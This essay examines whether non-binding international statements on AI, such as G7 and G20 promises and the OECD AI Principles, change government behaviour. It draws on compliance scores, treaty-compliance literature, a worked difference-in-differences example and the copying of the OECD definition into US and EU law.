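None of these promises concerns human oversight. The G7 leaders did promise in 2018 to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes", but by December 2025 the research group had scored compliance with only one of that year's 24 AI promises, the one on retraining.

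### What the grades leave out

The G20's perfect score on its 2023 promise to promote cooperation on AI shows that a compliance grade can mean little. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) rated Argentina and Mexico as only partly compliant. Two months later, the group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all 20 members full marks, including China, Russia and the United States. The standard was so low that taking part in one international meeting on AI was practically enough to avoid failing.

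Promises of a definite product are harder to keep. At Kananaskis the leaders promised a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria for the market. That promise got the lowest score, 31%, and no member fully complied. The promise of "taking actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%. The pattern has exceptions, and a vague promise to foster a common understanding of transnational repression scored only 56%.

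The choice of promises also affects the average. Wu and Kaur explain that analysts prefer promises that are measurable and that members can at least partly keep within a year. This makes sense for a yearly report, but it makes analysts less likely to choose slow or difficult promises, such as founding an international institution.

The most serious limitation is that the analysts count actions without asking what caused them. If a finance ministry had budgeted for AI training before the summit and spent the money afterwards, its government would get the same +1 as one that funded training because of the summit. Kirton, who directs the G20 group, concludes from the 92% average that governments do what their leaders promised. He may be right, but the scores don't show whether governments acted because of the promises.

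American conduct after the Rio summit is better evidence about causes than any average. President Biden's government agreed to the Rio declaration in November 2024, and Trump took office two months later. In the year after the summit, the United States scored 27%, the lowest of all members, with −1 on eight of the 13 promises, including those on biodiversity and women's employment. It got full marks on energy supply chains and fertiliser shortages, where the new government probably had its own reasons to act. The government's preferences changed while the promises stayed the same, and its conduct seems to have followed its preferences. This is only one country in an unusual year, but it matters for AI because any country that endorses a joint call may have a different government before anyone can carry it out.

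### Promises that governments would have kept anyway

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states comply with most treaties and that the threat of punishment does little to explain this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it did not follow that punishment mattered little.

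They illustrated the problem with an invented story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in a district that cut rehearsals and in one that did not, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing easier pieces. States also choose which agreements to make, so a low rate of violations may mean only that they promised very little.

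Downs and colleagues examined the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each is tempted to cheat. A cut of 5% is stable if each country threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because countries gain more by cheating on them. Even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

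If this is right, deep agreements without enforcement should be rare, and Downs and colleagues found few. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second, in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Even for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, often cited as a success, most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

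Abram and Antonia Chayes attributed most treaty violations to unclear rules, governments without the means to comply and unexpected economic change, rather than to attempts to cheat. They therefore recommended technical help, openness and ways to settle disputes. Downs and colleagues replied that this could not explain Japan's conduct under the naval treaty of the 1920s. Japan launched a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, and its navy would have known the ship's actual size.

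For AI, both accounts are plausible, but for different promises. A small country that doesn't test frontier models probably lacks testers, and British help would do more good than a penalty. A country that hosts a leading developer has an incentive to go easy on it while its competitors race ahead, and a non-binding text carries no penalty for doing so.

Another reply is to stop measuring success by compliance. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that whaling treaties, for much of their history, set total quotas at about the level the industry wanted. Governments complied almost perfectly on paper, but the quotas had little effect on whaling. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states met many environmental targets because their factories had stopped producing.

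Conversely, a government can break an ambitious promise and still improve a great deal. If it promised to test every frontier model before release but tested half, a strict analyst would record a failure, even though the government would have reduced the risk more than one that promised discussions and held them.

### A worked example

Comparing signatories with other countries is a more direct way to look for causes. Suppose 20 countries sign a statement calling for laws on independent testing of AI models, and 40 similar countries do not.

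| | With a testing law before | With one two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) | +40 points |
| 40 non-signatories | 4 (10%) | 12 (30%) | +20 points |

The share of countries with an oversight law rose by 40 percentage points among signatories, or eight laws, but it also rose by 20 points among countries that did not sign, perhaps because an AI incident had frightened everybody. Subtracting the second rise from the first, a method economists call difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of 20 points, or four laws. A naive estimate would attribute all eight laws to the statement.

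The second estimate is correct only if, without the statement, the signatories would have changed as much as the other countries did. That is doubtful, because governments that sign are often already preparing to act. Suppose seven of the signatories' eight new laws were already before parliament when they signed and would have passed anyway. The statement could then have caused at most one of the eight, or 5 points.

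The method can also underestimate the statement's effect. Suppose four of the eight new laws in non-signatory countries copied the statement. Without it, the increase in those countries would have been only 10 points, so the statement's effect on signatories would be 30 points, or six laws. Adding the four copied laws brings the total to ten. The same table is therefore compatible with a statement that produced one law and with a statement that produced ten. A researcher would have to read the history of each bill to find out which was closer to the truth.

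### Two answers from the same data

In 2005, political scientists debated a similar question about a binding treaty, the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept its Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

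von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She found that the share of countries with restrictions had fallen from 70% to 31% before they signed, mostly in the last four years. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so a comparison of signatories with non-signatories was largely a comparison of countries that had already reformed with countries that had not.

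Von Stein then used a statistical model to allow for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The treaty's effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost disappeared after that. She calculated that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the ordinary method found, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed, arguing in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract governments that intend to comply and also hold them to it later, when they are tempted to stop. A government may also reform early because it plans to sign a treaty or an AI statement, in which case some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the agreement.

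They also paired countries that had accepted the article with countries that had not, and found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases of acceptance. The countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in other respects, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after accepting the article, countries were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points.

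Simmons and Hopkins made a good case that technical choices, such as how to model the passage of time, explained much of the gap between the two results. But matching adjusts only for differences that researchers have measured, and Simmons and Hopkins's interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points. In a later review of the field, Simmons called the available remedies for selection "highly imperfect".

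Both teams had three decades of data and an outcome that was either present or absent in each year. Researchers studying AI declarations have about three years of data and vague outcomes such as "strengthened transparency", so they cannot yet estimate the declarations' average effect precisely.

A joint call may also have less effect than Article VIII. Von Stein thinks the effort of qualifying for the article kept out governments that did not mean to comply. A leader can endorse a joint call in an afternoon, so the signature is a weaker sign that the government means to comply, and breaking the promise has milder consequences.

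### Where non-binding agreements did better

The best-known evidence in favour of non-binding texts comes from environmental agreements. In 1998 David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff published a collection of case studies on how governments carry out environmental commitments. Some of the non-binding agreements studied were more ambitious than comparable treaties, and governments carried them out better.

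Pollution of the North Sea is a good example. Negotiations under the existing treaties had been slow and produced mostly cautious rules. In 1987 ministers from the countries around the sea pledged in London to cut the nutrients flowing into vulnerable areas, and the dangerous substances flowing from rivers, by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most countries roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed the one for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms. Compliance was mixed, but the countries achieved far more than they had under the earlier rules.

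A government that fears breaching a treaty will promise only what it is sure to deliver. If the text is not binding, its ministers can accept a precise and difficult target without that fear. The North Sea declaration was very precise but imposed little obligation, while most joint texts on AI impose little obligation and are also imprecise.

Voluntary schemes can also let governments test procedures before making them binding, as happened with trade in dangerous chemicals. In 1989 two UN bodies started a voluntary scheme under which exporters would send certain banned or severely restricted chemicals only to countries that had agreed to receive them. Governments learned from running it which procedures worked, and in 1998 they turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. The same approach would suit incident reports on AI, because nobody yet knows what a useful report should contain.

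These are case studies, and a few successes can't show how often soft agreements work. The North Sea governments were also rich neighbours whose voters cared about the sea. In 1988, the year after the declaration, a poisonous algal bloom and a virus that killed thousands of seals put pressure on them to act, much as the Hugging Face break-in did on governments in 2026. In 1991, EU laws on sewage and farm nitrates placed binding duties on those that were EU members.

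Victor himself later warned against drawing too much from such cases. In *Enforcing International Law*, he criticises the usual practice of agreeing on environmental commitments first and leaving enforcement for later. He considers the evidence for that practice misleading and thinks it does not apply to global warming. Frontier AI looks more like global warming than like phosphorus, because restraint would be expensive and the countries that matter most are competitors.

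Regular review seems to matter more than legal form. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* credits much of the success of the 1975 Helsinki accord to its review conferences, which focused international attention on human rights in the Soviet bloc and gave campaigners there something to organise around. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2017) treats legal form, how much an agreement demands and how it is reviewed as separate choices. Diplomats who can't get a binding text on AI could still ask for a demanding one with a yearly review.

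The G7 has tried using reviews with companies. In 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code, and then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies apply it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). Companies report on themselves, so this is much weaker than the Helsinki reviews, in which hostile governments questioned each other. Still, outsiders can compare the companies' answers from year to year.

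### A definition copied into law

The best evidence that a non-binding text on AI has influenced national law is that legislators copied the definition of an AI system that accompanied the OECD's AI Principles. The OECD's members and six other countries adopted the principles as a non-binding recommendation in May 2019, and G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them the next month.

| Text | Date | What the system works towards | What it can influence |
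|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | 2019 | "A given set of human-defined objectives" | "Real or virtual environments" |
| US National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | The same words | The same words |
| Revised OECD definition | November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | "Physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | The same words | The same words |

Two legislatures are very unlikely to have arrived at such phrases independently. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques. Negotiators dropped the list, and according to the final law's preamble, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. European officials also took part in the OECD's revision while negotiating the Act, so influence probably went both ways.

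This is unusually strong evidence on the question about citations in the four-part test, but the OECD influenced only the wording of the laws. The United States and the EU would have passed them anyway, using other definitions. The OECD made the definitions more alike, which helps companies that sell in both markets and governments that want to compare incidents.

Agreeing on a definition was also an easy kind of cooperation, because once two governments share one, neither gains much by secretly using another. Downs and colleagues would call this a coordination problem, where agreements hold without punishment. Delaying a profitable model while a competitor releases one is a different problem, and the definition's success is poor evidence that a non-binding text could solve it.

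The OECD's influence on human oversight is harder to establish. Its 2019 principles asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". A month earlier, an EU expert group had used the phrase "human agency and oversight", which the OECD adopted when it revised its principles in 2024. The EU's legal duty of human oversight therefore has a source within the EU, and the OECD seems to have borrowed from the EU on this point, although the 2024 texts alone could suggest the reverse.

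### Research on AI statements since 2025

Recent research on AI promises has mostly measured compliance. Kirton's December 2025 paper has no comparison group, and neither do the 2024 scores in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). The academics who scored companies on their White House commitments did not score any companies that had never signed. These studies help identify broken or empty promises, but they are weak evidence of what a declaration caused.

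A stronger study of the September call would apply the four-part test to the bills and budgets of each signatory and of similar countries that did not sign, such as Sweden and Lithuania. Twenty signatories are too few for reliable statistics, so the study would have to rely mainly on documents. Drafts of laws, ministers' briefings and records of budget meetings could show whether officials used the call to win an argument they would otherwise have lost. Many of those papers will stay closed for years, and until they open, governments can claim credit without anyone being able to check the claims against them.
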